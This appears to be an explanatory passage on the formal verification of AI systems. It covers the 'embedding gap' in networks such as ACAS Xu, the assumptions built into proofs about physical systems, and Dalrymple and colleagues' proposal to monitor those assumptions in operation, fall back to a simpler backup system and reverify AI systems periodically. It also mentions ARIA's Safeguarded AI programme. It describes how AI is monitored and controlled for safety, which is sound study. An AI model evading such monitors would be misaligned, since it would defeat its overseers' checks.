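Neural networks also have what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, between the numbers a network processes and the objects they represent. For example, an ACAS Xu network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder aircraft approaches from directly ahead, but this rule is defined by ranges of five measurements, such as distance and angle. If a faulty sensor reports the wrong angle, the network may give that advice with an aircraft directly ahead, even if a verifier has proved that it follows the rule.

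Proofs about physical systems therefore include assumptions about equipment and people. A 2015 verification of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, assumed that aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical problems. It covered only part of the system, and the researchers used simulations to study many of the problems they found.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring such assumptions during operation and switching to a simpler backup system if the world model seems wrong. They would also approve an AI for a limited time and require it to be verified again before it continues. Monitoring works best when a problem appears before it becomes dangerous. The household robot might detect that its brakes are weak only when it tries to avoid an obstacle, so it would have to test them regularly on the floor where it operates.

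The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research teams in areas including mathematics, formal verification and the use of safeguarded AI systems in society. There appears to be no published test yet in which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together guarantee the behaviour of an advanced AI system that controls physical equipment.
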